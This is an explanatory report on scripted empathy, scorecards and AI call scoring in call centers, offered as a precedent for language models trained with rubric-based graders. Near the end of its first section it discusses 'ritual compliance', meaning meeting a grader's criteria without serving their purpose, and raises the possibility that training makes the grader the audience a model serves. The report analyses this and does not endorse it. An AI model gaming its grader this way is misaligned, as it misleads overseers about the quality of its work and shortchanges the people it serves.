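# Scripted Empathy in Call Centers and Crisis Lines as a Precedent for Language Models Trained by Graders

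## What are scripted empathy, emotional labor and a transcript grader?

Scripted empathy is caring language that an employer prescribes for workers to use with customers or callers. It is best known from call centers, where supervisors often listen to live or recorded calls and mark whether the worker said the right things. Developers now train some language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar way. A grader, usually a second model, scores the first model's replies against a list of criteria, and the training makes high-scoring replies more common.

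### A speech about a broken cable

A caller reports that her cable television is out. Lewis (2016), in *Dear Customer Service Centers, Please Stop It With the Scripted Empathy*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, gives an example of the six-sentence reply she may get. It opens with "Let me begin, Mrs. Lewis, by thanking you". The agent thanks her for five years as a customer, which shows that the agent has her account open and treats her as a valued client. The agent repeats the thanks on the company's behalf by saying it appreciates her business, then apologizes, using the word "sincerely". Next, the agent claims common ground by mentioning being a cable customer too, one who likes sports and movies with the family and so can understand the inconvenience. By saying "I get frustrated, too", the agent attributes a feeling to the caller that she has not mentioned and claims to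 share it. Only the last sentence, in which the agent restates the problem and asks her to confirm it, has any bearing on the repair.

Lewis offered the speech as an illustration, so it does not show what any particular company required. For evidence of that, she turned to former employees, including Arthur, an IT professional who had worked in customer support for Comcast and Apple. He told her that Comcast agents who did not say a thing "a very specific way" got "dinged", and that three dings in a month meant a meeting with the area manager and perhaps dismissal. A Comcast spokeswoman replied that the company gives its agents "suggested guides", not scripts, and Apple also denied scripting. One former employee's recollection and a spokeswoman's denial do not settle much about Comcast, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as a script.

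### From full script to loose stages

The linguist Deborah Cameron studied seven British call centers, including those of an auto insurer, a bank and a rail booking service. In *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) uses "scripting" only when the employer specifies every word the operator says. A prompt sheet lists the moves the operator should make, in order, but leaves the wording open. Some centers give only general guidelines for the "staging" of a call and let the operator decide how many moves each stage needs. Others mix these methods. By these definitions, the speech in *Fortune* is a full script, while the program that Arthur described at Apple, with three explicit steps for each call, is closer to a prompt sheet. Elsewhere in this report, "script" means any wording or conversational steps that an employer sets in advance.

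Empathy can appear at any point on the scale. The auto insurer's guidelines recommended lines such as "was anyone hurt?" and "that must have been very distressing for you". The question also gets information that the insurer might need anyway, while the statement only conveys concern. Either can be an audited phrase, a wording or step that earns the worker credit when a checker finds it.

Employers have several reasons to script. One center in Cameron's sample was introducing what it called a "standard telephone speech". Managers told operators that the aim was better service, while a memo to supervisors expressed hope for shorter calls. Cameron's evidence is strongest on what companies asked for. She had detailed written materials from only four of the seven centers, and none of the centers she visited let her record calls, so her article does not show how closely operators followed the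 wording.

These employers set rules for the manner of speaking as well as the words, including tone, pace and the sound of a smile. Cameron calls such rules "styling". One directory assistance center instructed operators in its manual to sound "as if you have been waiting for that particular call all day". It also expected them to finish a standard enquiry in 32 seconds or less.

### Emotional labor

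Emotional labor is managing one's feelings or their display because the job requires it. For example, a call center worker may have to make an effort to sound delighted by strangers' enquiries many times an hour. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild coined the term in *The Managed Heart* (1983), defining it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", which the worker sells for a wage. She calls the same effort in private life emotion work. Callers can't see the worker's face, so in a call center the display has to come through voice and wording.

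Hochschild's main example is the flight attendant. At Delta Airlines' training center, she watched a pilot urge a room of trainees to "Really smile. Really lay it on." She compares this work with that of a boy in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory, whose feelings about wallpaper did not affect the rolls he made. An attendant's friendliness is part of what the passenger buys, and the service is worse if being friendly looks like an effort. So the attendant must also hide tiredness and irritation.

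Hochschild deliberately chose Delta as an extreme case. The airline put unusual weight on service and its attendants had no union, so she could see how far such demands can go. She calls emotional labor "potentially good", because nobody wants a surly waitress or a crabby bank clerk. For her, the moral problem lies in who profits from the work and on what terms.

She took from the theater a distinction between two ways of producing the display:

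- Surface acting is showing a required feeling without trying to feel it, as when an irritated agent apologizes in a warm voice.
- Deep acting is trying to bring about the required feeling so that the display follows from it, as when the agent pictures her own evening with a dead television until she does feel sorry for the caller.

Researchers have since asked whether one of these wears workers down more than the other.

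Hochschild's terms describe the worker's side of the exchange, while the linguist Norman Fairclough's term "synthetic personalization" describes the listener's. He introduced it in 1989, and Fairclough (1993), *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse*, defines it as "the simulation in institutional settings of the person-to-person communication of ordinary conversation". His examples in that paper come from universities. A polytechnic's job advertisement calls the reader "you" and the institution "we", as if speaking to one person, though it addresses every engineer who reads the newspaper. The cable speech creates the same impression by mentioning the customer's surname and how long they have been a customer, details any agent could read off a screen.

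Although Fairclough calls this "synthetic", he thinks conversational language can open institutions to people whom formal language kept out. But he worries about trust, because once people know that organizations imitate friendly talk for effect, they may not be able to tell when friendly talk is real.

### Crisis lines

A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service for people in acute distress, including suicidal people. Examples include Samaritans in Britain and the 988 line in the United States. In *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality*, a doctoral thesis on call centers, Hultgren (2008) writes that the usual distinction is that governments or charities fund helplines to offer free advice in a crisis, while call centers more often belong to commercial organizations. She adds that many services described as helplines could equally be called call centers.

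Call centers and crisis lines differ more in their aims than in their equipment. A cable company wants to fix the fault, keep the customer and keep the call short. The rail booking center that Cameron studied set its operators a target of four minutes per transaction. Someone who contacts a crisis line may not have a problem that anyone can fix, and sympathy is a large part of the service itself rather than something that accompanies a repair. Much of that sympathy takes the form of active listening, which means showing attention by reflecting, paraphrasing and acknowledging what the speaker says.

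Crisis line workers also have to find things out, above all whether the caller is in danger, and callers may not volunteer this. A required line like "I get frustrated, too" is there for the impression it makes, but a required question about suicide gets an answer the worker can act on, even if the question sounded stiff.

### Training a model with a transcript grader

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next and picks one more or less at random according to those probabilities, so it may reply differently to the same conversation. Reinforcement learning uses this variety by trying out many replies and shifting the probabilities toward the ones that earned a high score, called the reward. The model in training is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing what to say next.

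For something like arithmetic, a simple program can check the answer and return the reward. Nobody can check sympathy that way, so the reward has to come from a judgment. A transcript grader is a model or person that reads the conversation and returns the score. It usually works from a rubric, a list of written criteria, often with weights. One common form of the training goes like this:

1. The policy receives a conversation up to the point where a reply is due, and writes several alternative replies.
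2. The grader reads each reply and scores it against the rubric.
3. The training program compares the scores within that group and adjusts the policy, so that the better-scoring replies become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.
4. The cycle repeats with other conversations, many thousands of times.

Suppose the conversation is the call about the cable, and the rubric has four items: apologize, acknowledge the customer's feelings, restate the problem, and say what happens next. A reply that only promises a technician for Tuesday meets one item, while a reply that does all four gets full marks, at least under the simple rule in *RubricArmor* (2026), where the reward is the share of criteria passed. After the adjustment, the policy is a little more likely to write fuller replies to this customer, and probably to others with similar complaints. This can happen without the policy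 seeing the rubric. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for instance, the policy gets only the question, and the rubric goes to the grader, which stays fixed throughout.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Scale AI, describe an early and clear version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. It wrote sixteen answers to each question, and a second model graded them against a rubric of seven to twenty items made for that question. On a test built from clinical conversations, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose grader had given each answer a mark from one to ten. This result favors checklists, but a generic list applied to every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because the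 generic items missed what the particular question needed.

Other groups have applied the same method to empathy. In *RLVER* (2025), the reward comes from a simulated user, played by a language model, whose emotion score rises or falls between 0 and 100 after each reply. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) have a model write a new rubric at every turn, because a person may need reassurance early in a conversation and practical advice later. They warn against "exaggerated or formulaic displays of empathy" in their description of good emotional support, so people who build these systems know about the danger of canned sympathy.

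Their results also show how much a score can depend on the grader. On one empathy test, Huang and colleagues' best method scored about 96 with one model as judge, 84 with another and 38 with a third. It beat the earlier methods under all three, which is some evidence that it is better, but the judges were all models rather than people in distress.

### Ritual compliance

Ritual compliance is satisfying the letter of a criterion without serving its purpose, and it is possible with any list of criteria. Supervisors in call centers mark calls against a list of points called a scorecard. A scorecard might give credit for acknowledging the caller's feelings, presumably so that callers feel heard. An agent complies ritually if she interrupts a caller's story to say "that must be frustrating" and earns the credit without having taken in what the caller was telling her.

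She has not necessarily lied, since the outage probably is frustrating and she may well believe so. To lie is to assert something you believe is false so that the listener will accept it. An agent with no cable subscription lies when she recites the line about being "a cable customer myself". Her lie might also be ritual compliance, if it earns a point for rapport without building any.

Incompetence also differs from ritual compliance. An agent who tries hard to comfort a caller but chooses a clumsy phrase has failed at the purpose, and she may lose the point on the scorecard too. Someone who complies ritually can score extremely well.

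People can mean a stock phrase. "I'm sorry for your loss" is as formulaic as anything in a call center manual, but mourners say it to each other sincerely and take comfort from it. Scripts can also help people learn, and Woydack (2019) argues that successful call center agents draw on a variety of skills that they learned with the help of scripts. Familiar words alone are therefore poor evidence of ritual compliance. Judging that requires checking whether the phrase fits what the caller said and whether anything in the rest of the conversation follows from it, and a checker who looks only for the phrase will not do this.

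The term "ritual compliance" can apply to a language model even though people dispute whether models believe or feel anything. It depends only on a criterion, the criterion's purpose and what the words accomplish, while lying and sincerity depend on what the speaker believes or feels.

Call center agents and trained models are very different, but both are rewarded for what a checker can find in a record of the conversation. A supervisor with a scorecard reviews the agent's calls, live or recorded, and the result affects her standing and sometimes her job. A grader with a rubric scores the model's transcripts, and the scores shape how the model writes from then on. Cameron describes call center operators as speaking to a "dual audience", the customer on the line and the supervisor who may be listening. Some operators she interviewed said that in practice they put the supervisor first, because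 the supervisor's judgment had more immediate consequences. The comparison is meant to test whether training similarly makes the grader the audience that matters most for a model.

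## How do call centers turn empathy into a score?

In her thesis on call centers, Hultgren studied how two companies scored their agents' calls in the 2000s: Thistle Insurance, whose Glasgow center she visited, and Mermaid Mobile, a phone company in Denmark. She interviewed managers and agents, collected manuals and scoring sheets, and sat in on two of Thistle's review sessions.

### A call at Thistle

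Suppose a customer phones Thistle Insurance because her pension withdrawal form has not arrived. The agent must answer with the exact words "Good morning Thistle Insurance how may I help you", but he has more freedom after that. The company's two-page *Dictionary of Behavioural Standards* divides a call into sixteen moves, from the welcome to the goodbye, with examples of each. To show empathy, he might say "I understand that must be really frustrating for you", "I do appreciate your patience" or "I'm sorry you've had that experience". Thistle also made its agents attend a Saturday course on empathy.

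Thistle records every call but grades only a few. Each month a coach, an experienced agent with special training, randomly picks five of an agent's calls if the agent did well the month before, and up to ten if not. Hultgren's contact at Thistle said agents take 25 to 30 calls a day, so the coach grades one or two in every hundred. Agents don't know when the review is coming and can't prepare for it.

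If the coach picks the call about the missing form, she scores it against Thistle's *Scoring Criteria*. One page covers accuracy, which includes checking the caller's identity and giving the right policy details. Three more pages cover quality, under headings taken from the company's brand values, such as "Honest dialogue" and "Simplicity". Each criterion has a maximum number of points and a set of "indicators", which are things the coach should listen for. "Clear & concise", for example, is worth up to six points, and its indicators include a good pace and not too much jargon. For rapport, the agent should give his name, ask for the caller's name and use it, and do something unusual for a business call, such as asking how the caller is or mentioning the weather.

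The indicators let a coach score warmth by checking whether the agent did some of the things a caring person might do. The coach doesn't have to decide whether the agent cared about the missing form.

The review lasts ninety minutes. The coach plays a call, asks the agent what he thought of it, discusses it with him and then reveals the grade. In one review that Hultgren watched, a caller's date of birth had shown that his birthday was coming up, and the coach said the agent should have asked whether the caller had plans. In another, the coach praised a male agent for joking and "flirting" with a female caller. The grades affect the agent's end-of-year bonus and his chance of a raise. He can appeal, but 80 to 90% of the original decisions stand.

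### Mystery callers at Mermaid

Mermaid paid a consultancy to have people phone in as ordinary customers and score the service they got. The company did not record every call, but team leaders gave separate monthly feedback on calls that the agents had taped themselves. The company and the consultancy had written the scoring criteria together, as questions worth points. One criterion, worth seven points, was whether the agent had asked at least two questions to clarify the problem, such as "Are you able to make other calls?"

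Two questions are easy to count, and a good agent will often need to ask that many because several faults can stop a phone from sending messages. But two pointless questions also meet the criterion, and an agent who finds the fault with one good question fails it. The mystery caller also has no real fault to fix, so she can report what the agent asked but not whether the answers would have helped find one.

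Mermaid calculated scores and commissions for its agents as a group, so a bad call affected the individual agent less than it did at Thistle. It posted the scores on the walls. Hultgren thinks pressure from Danish trade unions partly explains the lighter surveillance. But Mermaid weighted selling as heavily as solving the customer's problem in its evaluations, and it presented rapport to its agents mainly as a way to sell more.

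### Quality against the clock

The same agents also had to meet time targets.

| | Thistle Insurance | Mermaid Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Target length of a call | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Target for finishing up afterward | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 10% of logged-in time |
| Target for answering | 90% of calls within 15 seconds | 80% of calls within 20 to 30 seconds |
| Some quality criteria | Use the caller's name; make conversation; explain clearly | Ask at least two clarifying questions; repeat what was agreed |
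| Who scores quality | A coach, from recordings | Consultants posing as customers |

Some of the quality criteria save time. A clear explanation or a recap can prevent a misunderstanding that would lead to a second call. Even the two clarifying questions may shorten a call if they reveal the fault early.

The conflict is sharpest over small talk and sympathy. A Thistle agent who asks about a caller's birthday and listens to the answer could easily spend thirty of his 225 seconds on it, and agents rarely made small talk in the calls that Hultgren collected. They also got feedback on time more often than on quality. Thistle's software timed everything they did, including toilet breaks, and produced a daily report, while the coach graded a handful of calls once a month.

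One agent told Hultgren that his greatest pleasure at work was chatting to customers and making them feel good. His supervisor often reprimanded him for it. After he deliberately kept his calls short for a month, he found a handwritten note on his statistics: "Massive reduction in handle time this month. Keep up the good work!"

Managers told Hultgren that quality came first, but many agents told her the opposite. The agents are probably more reliable on this point, because Hultgren suspects that some of them took her for a consultant working for senior management, which would have given them a reason to repeat the official line. The complaint is still current. In CapRadio's *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), call center nurses at Kaiser, an American health company, say that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings above quality and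 safety.

### Why managers score phrases

An experienced supervisor could simply listen to a call and judge whether it went well. Managers have several reasons for wanting something more rigid.

Thistle's managers talked most proudly about consistency. The phone system sent each call to any free agent in Glasgow, Derry or Bangalore, and the company wanted customers to get the same service from all of them. One manager told Hultgren about an elderly customer who wrote in to praise "Mara" for handling all her enquiries, when she had spoken to six different women. Hultgren is not sure the story is true, but the manager told it as an example of what Thistle was aiming for.

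Required wording can also protect the company legally. An agent who skips the security check may give a stranger someone's pension details, and a recording can settle a dispute about what an agent promised. Legal protection is a good reason to score the items on Thistle's accuracy page, but a much weaker reason to score the empathy sentences, since a customer is unlikely to sue an insurer because an agent didn't thank her for her patience.

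Fairness to the agents also matters, because checkers disagree when they go by their own judgment, and at Thistle their disagreements cost agents money. One coach insisted that agents tell callers they will be back in a "minute" rather than a "moment", because "minute" was more precise. One agent said a coach had criticized him for asking too many questions in one review and too few in another, though he thought he had done much the same in both. Another lost points for saying "held in Estate" instead of "held in your Estate" and won his appeal only after several coaches had reassessed the call and looked in dictionaries.

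Thistle's senior managers eventually learned that some assessors were relying on their impressions because they found the scorecard too fragmented to capture a real conversation. The managers responded by making the criteria more standardized. This may well have helped assessors agree with each other, but they could all agree that an agent used the caller's name twice and still be wrong about whether the caller felt looked after.

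Finally, new agents need to learn what to say. Larry Hunter, a management professor, collected about 800 survey responses from workers at a large telecommunications company. The workers said that scripts improved their skills and made the job easier, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, but those who had been there longer tended to like scripts less. Heavier scripting was also associated with more burnout. The difference between newer and more experienced workers suggests that scripts are most useful early on, and that a company could score its experienced agents less strictly.

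### Totals, critical errors and outcomes

Thistle's scorecard combines the weighted points for all the criteria into one grade, so courtesy can make up for mistakes. Thistle took points off both for giving a caller wrong information and for forgetting to use her name. On a 100-point scorecard with 20 points for accuracy, an agent who greets the caller warmly, sympathizes with her and tells her the wrong deadline would get 80. Daniel Ostgaard, a consultant quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, warned employers about agents who have "great courtesy and presentation on the phone" and "give bad information all the time".

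One remedy is the critical error, which fails the whole call however well the agent did otherwise. COPC (2024), a consultancy that grew out of an industry standard for call centers, advises managers in its training manual to start with these errors when they design a scorecard. The trade magazine APAC CIO Outlook (2016) gives the examples of mistreating the customer, costing the business money unnecessarily, and saying something that could make the company legally liable. COPC's *Compliance Critical Error* also includes breaches of a company's policies and ethical guidelines.

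Under this design, the agent who gave the wrong deadline fails. A crisis line could likewise fail a counselor who doesn't ask about suicide. The design works best when an error is easy to recognize. Anyone can check a deadline, but "mistreating the customer" is partly a matter of opinion, and if it is a critical error, one coach's opinion decides the whole grade. COPC therefore recommends calibration, which means checking that evaluators score consistently and accurately, with an expert in that line of business as the reference.

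COPC's manual also argues against adding up points for politeness. It says that customers expect a minimum of courtesy and are unhappy if they don't get it, but that extra courtesy does not make them happier. The manual presents this as a lesson from consulting work and gives no data. If this is right, and sympathy works the same way, a scorecard should check only that the agent was civil. An agent who says three caring things would deserve no more credit than one who says a single caring thing at the right moment.

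Managers can check COPC's claim themselves. COPC tells them to survey their own customers and use regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to find out which parts of a call go with overall satisfaction, then put those parts on the scorecard. This is sensible advice, and a company that follows it will at least find out if it is scoring something customers don't notice. The results still need careful interpretation, because a customer whose problem was solved may remember everything about the agent more kindly, including the sympathy.

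A company can also ignore the agent's words and instead survey customers or count how many call again about the same problem. Agents will find it harder to improve a repeat-call rate by reciting a phrase. But outcomes depend on much that the agent doesn't control. Steffanie Wilk, another management professor quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, found that call center workers often know how to help, for instance by waiving a late fee, but have no authority to do it. Customers angry at the policy then give the agent lower ratings. Repeat-call rates are flawed in a different way, because customers who have given up don't call back either.

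Surveys about single calls can also mislead. COPC points out that a customer may be satisfied with each contact but not with the experience as a whole. The customer with the missing form might have five pleasant conversations about it, rate every agent highly, and still not have the form.

### Software that scores every call

Tethr, which sells software for analyzing calls, says in its advice on scorecards that supervisors have traditionally reviewed less than 1% of an agent's conversations each month. To compare one month with the next, they rely on things that happen in nearly every call, like the greeting, which is reasonable when they hear so few.

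Such small samples are a poor way to measure sympathy, because many calls give the agent no reason to express it. This was true of 60 of the 79 Thistle calls that Hultgren analyzed. If those calls were typical, a coach who picked five at random would have about a one in four chance of finding none that called for sympathy. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, since Hultgren's calls included some between colleagues, but an agent's empathy score for the month could still depend on a single remark.

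Software removes that limit by scoring every call. Cisco (2026) says its call center product does this for voice and text and lets human evaluators adjust the scores. Sellers are less clear about what counts as empathy. ElevateAI advertises a "Be Empathetic" score that managers can use to compare teams, and promotes the data for training AI to "mirror the best of human connections". Tethr is more specific about phrases, though its examples concern helpfulness more than sympathy. It recommends giving credit for "advocacy statements" such as "I can help you with that", and suggests an agent might get five points for avoiding phrases like "There's nothing I can do" and none for using them.

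Sometimes there is nothing the agent can do. Tethr says the agent should tell the customer what is possible instead, and that a company whose agents often say they are powerless may need to change its policies. That is reasonable, but the agent loses the points in the meantime.

Companies already use software of this kind. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on matters such as wills and probate, says AI lets it review all its customer conversations, which it describes as a way of "ensuring empathy remains at the heart of the support we provide" (Rose, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, 2026). Fast-food chains also use AI to evaluate how their workers deal with customers (QSR Web, *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns*, 2026).

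The best evidence on how common this is comes from a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call center workers in Britain, reported in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). In telecommunications and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded. This typically included sentiment analysis, in which software classifies what people say as positive or negative, but the 81.3% figure is for recording, not sentiment analysis. Union representatives at eight call centers told the researchers that sentiment scores could affect up to 40% of performance-based pay. This is an estimate of the maximum, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

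Some workers said their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually assured them that it analyzed only the technical content of a call. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also judged tone, and that it might penalize certain accents or disadvantage neurodiverse workers. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so these suspicions are unconfirmed. An agent at Thistle could argue with the coach about a word, but a worker who can't see the software's criteria will find it hard to disprove an error or correct her own behavior.

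When every call is scored, an agent no longer suffers because a coach happened to pick her worst day. The scores can still be inaccurate. If the software misreads her accent, it will misread it on every call, so scoring more calls won't correct the error.

Insight7's *Evaluating Empathy and Resolution in Recorded Customer Calls*, another seller's guide, recommends having an experienced reviewer and the software score the same 100 calls, and checking that they agree on empathy at least 80% of the time. This is a target, not a finding about how well any product performs. If the reviewer passes 80 of the 100 calls on empathy, a program can reach the target by passing every call without analyzing any of them. Even agreement based on analyzing the calls would only show that the software can reproduce the reviewer's scores, which may not match how the callers judged the calls.

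Letting people correct the software seems to help. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could overrule it. In other workplaces, reviews were hard to get and many managers did not understand how the software worked. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of this kind of management from December 2027, while Britain has no comparable law.

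The same software may do more good when call centers use it to coach agents than when they use it to judge them. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, describes an experiment with support staff at an American software company. Agents who chose to read frequent AI feedback improved on a measure of performance, although they may have been keener to improve to begin with. The gain was smaller when the feedback also compared them with their colleagues.

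## What do agents do when their phrases are scored?

Agents tend to satisfy a rule in the quickest way they can, and they shorten or skip many of the required steps that take time. The most detailed evidence comes from Hultgren, who compared what agents said in 79 calls at Thistle Insurance and 108 at Mermaid Mobile with what the companies had told them to say.

### Names, small talk and goodbyes

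Thistle gave its agents three ways to build rapport: making small talk, ending on a personal note such as "I do hope you enjoy your holiday", or using the caller's name at least twice. Agents used the name at least twice in 45 of the 79 calls (57%), made small talk in five (6.3%), and ended on a personal note in three (3.8%).

Hultgren attributes this to time. Saying a name takes less than a second and doesn't invite a reply, while a caller may answer a question about the weather at length. Time is probably most of the explanation, but agents also have more opportunities to use a name. The caller's name is on the screen in nearly every call, while an agent can only wish someone a good holiday if the holiday has come up.

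Agents were required to say the name twice, but in 27 calls they said it three times or more, and one agent said it seven times. An agent who only wanted the credit would have stopped at two, so habit or a wish to be on the safe side probably played a part. In 21 calls agents said the name once, and in 13 they never said it, although it was about the easiest credit on offer. Their behavior doesn't look like a careful effort to get the highest score for the least work.

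Hultgren leaves open whether hearing one's name so often builds any rapport, and using names can damage it. One agent greeted a caller named Kat as "Pat" and had to apologize. Other agents told Hultgren about callers who disliked being called by their first name, and about doctors who expected their title. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who isn't sure what to call someone can avoid using a name, but a Thistle agent who did this would break a rule.

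### Which rules agents followed

The next table gives the number of calls in which agents followed a rule, out of the calls where Hultgren judged that the rule applied and could tell whether the agent had followed it.

| Rule | Thistle | Mermaid |
|---|---|---|
| Show that you are listening ("uh huh", "right") | 49 of 49 | 91 of 95 |
| Sum up the call or what will happen next | 30 of 31 | 36 of 36 |
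| Show empathy | 16 of 19 | – |
| Acknowledge the request | 36 of 66 | 23 of 83 |
| Use the required greeting | 37 of 71 | 0 of 78 |
| Check that the caller understands | 22 of 67 | 15 of 84 |
| Thank the caller for calling | 15 of 63 | 0 of 79 |

The empathy figure suggests that agents under time pressure do not drop every courtesy. Thistle agents nearly always responded when a caller described some kind of trouble. However, the sample is small, and the standard may have been low, since Hultgren counts "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid" as expressions of empathy.

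Thistle suggested that agents check a caller's understanding with questions like "How do you feel about that now?" Agents left the check out in 45 of 67 calls, and when they did make it, they often said only "OK?" with a rising tone. In one of these calls, a woman who ran her company's pension scheme asked whether Thistle had recorded an employee's new salary. The agent said it had and added "OK?" She thanked him and said goodbye. It would have been odd to ask her how she felt about it. "OK?" was enough for this call, though a confused caller might need more.

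The rules may account for only part of the high figures at the top of the table, since people also say "uh huh" and sum up what they have agreed in conversations that nobody scores. Agents at Mermaid often told callers what they were doing while they searched the system, although Mermaid, unlike Thistle, had no rule about it. Hultgren concludes that much of what looks like compliance would have happened anyway. To know how much, she would have needed calls from agents doing the same job without the rules.

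Phrases that people don't normally say are a better test, and agents complied with these much less often. Mermaid's agents never followed the greeting rule or thanked a caller for calling. At least one agent knew she was being recorded, because she told her caller that the conversation was being recorded for a study. If the recording affected the agents at all, it probably made them more careful than usual.

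Female agents followed the rules more than male agents in both countries, and British agents followed them more than Danish ones. Hultgren thinks the prescribed style clashes with a Danish preference for getting to the point. The pay systems may also explain some of the difference between the countries, since a poor score cost an individual agent more at Thistle than at Mermaid.

### Where the wording and the purpose come apart

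A man named Mark phones Thistle and asks who he is speaking to. "My name is Steve", says the agent. Mark calls him Steve four times in quick succession while saying hello, offering a policy number and finding that he has just lost it. Steve asks Mark to confirm his address as a security check. After Mark does so, Steve says "that's great you're talking to Steve what can I do for you?"

Thistle required agents to give their names, and Steve had already given his. Introducing himself again could not have earned him anything, so he wasn't gaming the scorecard. He seems to have said the line because he usually said it at that point in the call. Hultgren notes that it could have sounded rude, as if Steve were making a point of allowing Mark to use his first name. Mark didn't seem to mind and went on with his question.

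Slips like this were common. Thistle's greeting changed with the time of day, and agents very often said "good morning" in the afternoon. One Mermaid agent admitted that he sometimes answered his phone at home with the company greeting. Hultgren compares these slips with one the sociologist Robin Leidner made while working the till at a McDonald's for her research. After a customer ordered a hamburger and a large Coke, Leidner asked if the customer wanted something to drink. Repetition could produce such mistakes without any scoring, but a fixed wording does stop agents from choosing a greeting that works all day.

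Scoring by form can also miss sympathy that an agent does express. A Mermaid customer said that the data subscription he had ordered two days earlier didn't seem to be working. The agent replied with one emphatic word, *nå*, which Hultgren translates as "right", and then asked for his phone number. Hultgren explains that *nå*, said with a falling tone, means something like "that's a shame" and also shows that the agent accepts some responsibility. Mermaid's materials suggested "I will help you with the issue". The agent's reply was quicker and arguably warmer, but a checker looking for the suggested sentence could miss it.

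This is a prediction about the checker, because Hultgren does not report the call's score. Mermaid used mystery callers, who would have heard the tone themselves and might have given the credit. The risk is greater with software that scores calls from a written transcript, where "right" looks the same whatever the agent's tone.

A score can also fail to distinguish a routine response from a skilled one. One caller asked Thistle bluntly for a fund value, and the agent said "yeah of course I can". Another hesitantly explained that he was trying to find out what had happened to figures he had been promised. His agent apologized that he'd "had to phone TWICE for the same matter" and offered to look into it. Both agents acknowledged the request, as the rule required. Hultgren points out that they also matched their manner to the caller's, which the scorecard had no category for.

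Sometimes two rules conflict. Thistle wanted agents to show empathy but also to avoid negative language, including "Unfortunately, I can't do that". One caller was emigrating to New Zealand and wanted to cash in his pension policy. The agent told him that she was afraid he couldn't, and that he would have to wait until he retired. "I'm afraid" softens the bad news, but it is part of the kind of sentence that Thistle discouraged. Hultgren found other refusals in which agents showed regret and broke the rule against negative language at the same time.

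An agent could satisfy both rules, for example by saying she could see this was awkward with the move coming up, then explaining how the caller could draw the pension later. That takes longer and may leave him unsure whether the answer is no. A clear "I'm afraid you can't" may be kinder to someone about to leave the country.

### Why a bonus for phrases can reduce listening

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice he provides. If she pays a bonus for speed, he has a reason to give less attention to everything else.

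The same reasoning applies to an agent who divides her effort between listening, which nobody measures, and saying the phrases on a scorecard. Call these amounts of effort L and P, and let b be the bonus for each unit of P. The following numbers are invented. Suppose she likes helping people, so that a unit of listening is worth 6 to her without any pay. A unit of phrases is worth 3, plus the bonus. Effort is also tiring, and increasingly so. Her benefit, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is

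6L + (3 + b)P − ½L² − ½P² − ½LP

The last term connects the two tasks, so listening becomes more tiring as she gives more attention to the phrases. She will add effort to each task until the strain of another unit equals the gain from it. For listening, this happens when L + ½P = 6, and for phrases when P + ½L = 3 + b. Together, these equations give P = 4b/3 and L = 6 − 2b/3.

| Bonus (b) | Effort on phrases (P) | Effort on listening (L) | Total effort |
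|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the agent works twice as hard as she did without one, but she has stopped listening. Her manager, who sees only the phrases, would think she was steadily improving.

A bonus for phrases can still be worthwhile if the extra phrases are worth more to the company than the listening lost. In this example, each extra unit of phrases reduces listening by half a unit. If the scores are perfectly accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula therefore sets the best bonus at the value of a unit of phrases to the company minus half the value of a unit of listening. If phrases are worth 3 and listening 4, the best bonus is 1. If listening is worth 8, the formula gives −1, and the company should pay no bonus for phrases. Inaccurate scores are a reason to make any bonus smaller, because they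 make pay depend partly on luck, which is a burden for a worker who dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a special case. Suppose the worker has a single pool of attention to divide, and the service is worthless without the part nobody can measure. Any bonus for the measured part then leads her to give it all her attention, so the best contract is a fixed wage. The proof assumes, as many economic models do not, that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. This seems to fit the Thistle agent who most enjoyed chatting to customers, but it would not fit someone who does nothing without a bonus.

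The effect reverses when one task makes the other easier, and the term connecting the two tasks in the equation then has a plus sign. An agent has to listen to a caller's problem to sum it up correctly, so a bonus for accurate summaries should also produce more listening. This is a good argument for scoring steps that require attention, and for being careful about scoring phrases that an agent can say without it.

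Another solution in the paper is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. In a call center, one person might check the caller's identity and another, who isn't timed, might deal with the problem. The drawback is that callers would have to be transferred.

Hultgren's calls fit the model fairly well if speed is the measured task, since agents mostly dropped the courtesies that take longest. But the calls don't test the model, because she could not compare the same agents under stronger and weaker incentives.

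### Two experiments with monitoring

Workers can also cheat outright. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied how much such behavior depends on the chance of getting caught.

A field experiment took place at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more when more people agreed to give, so they had a reason to report pledges that nobody had made. The company phoned some of the donors back to check. For the experiment, it varied how much of this checking employees could see, so that cheating seemed riskier at some times and places than at others.

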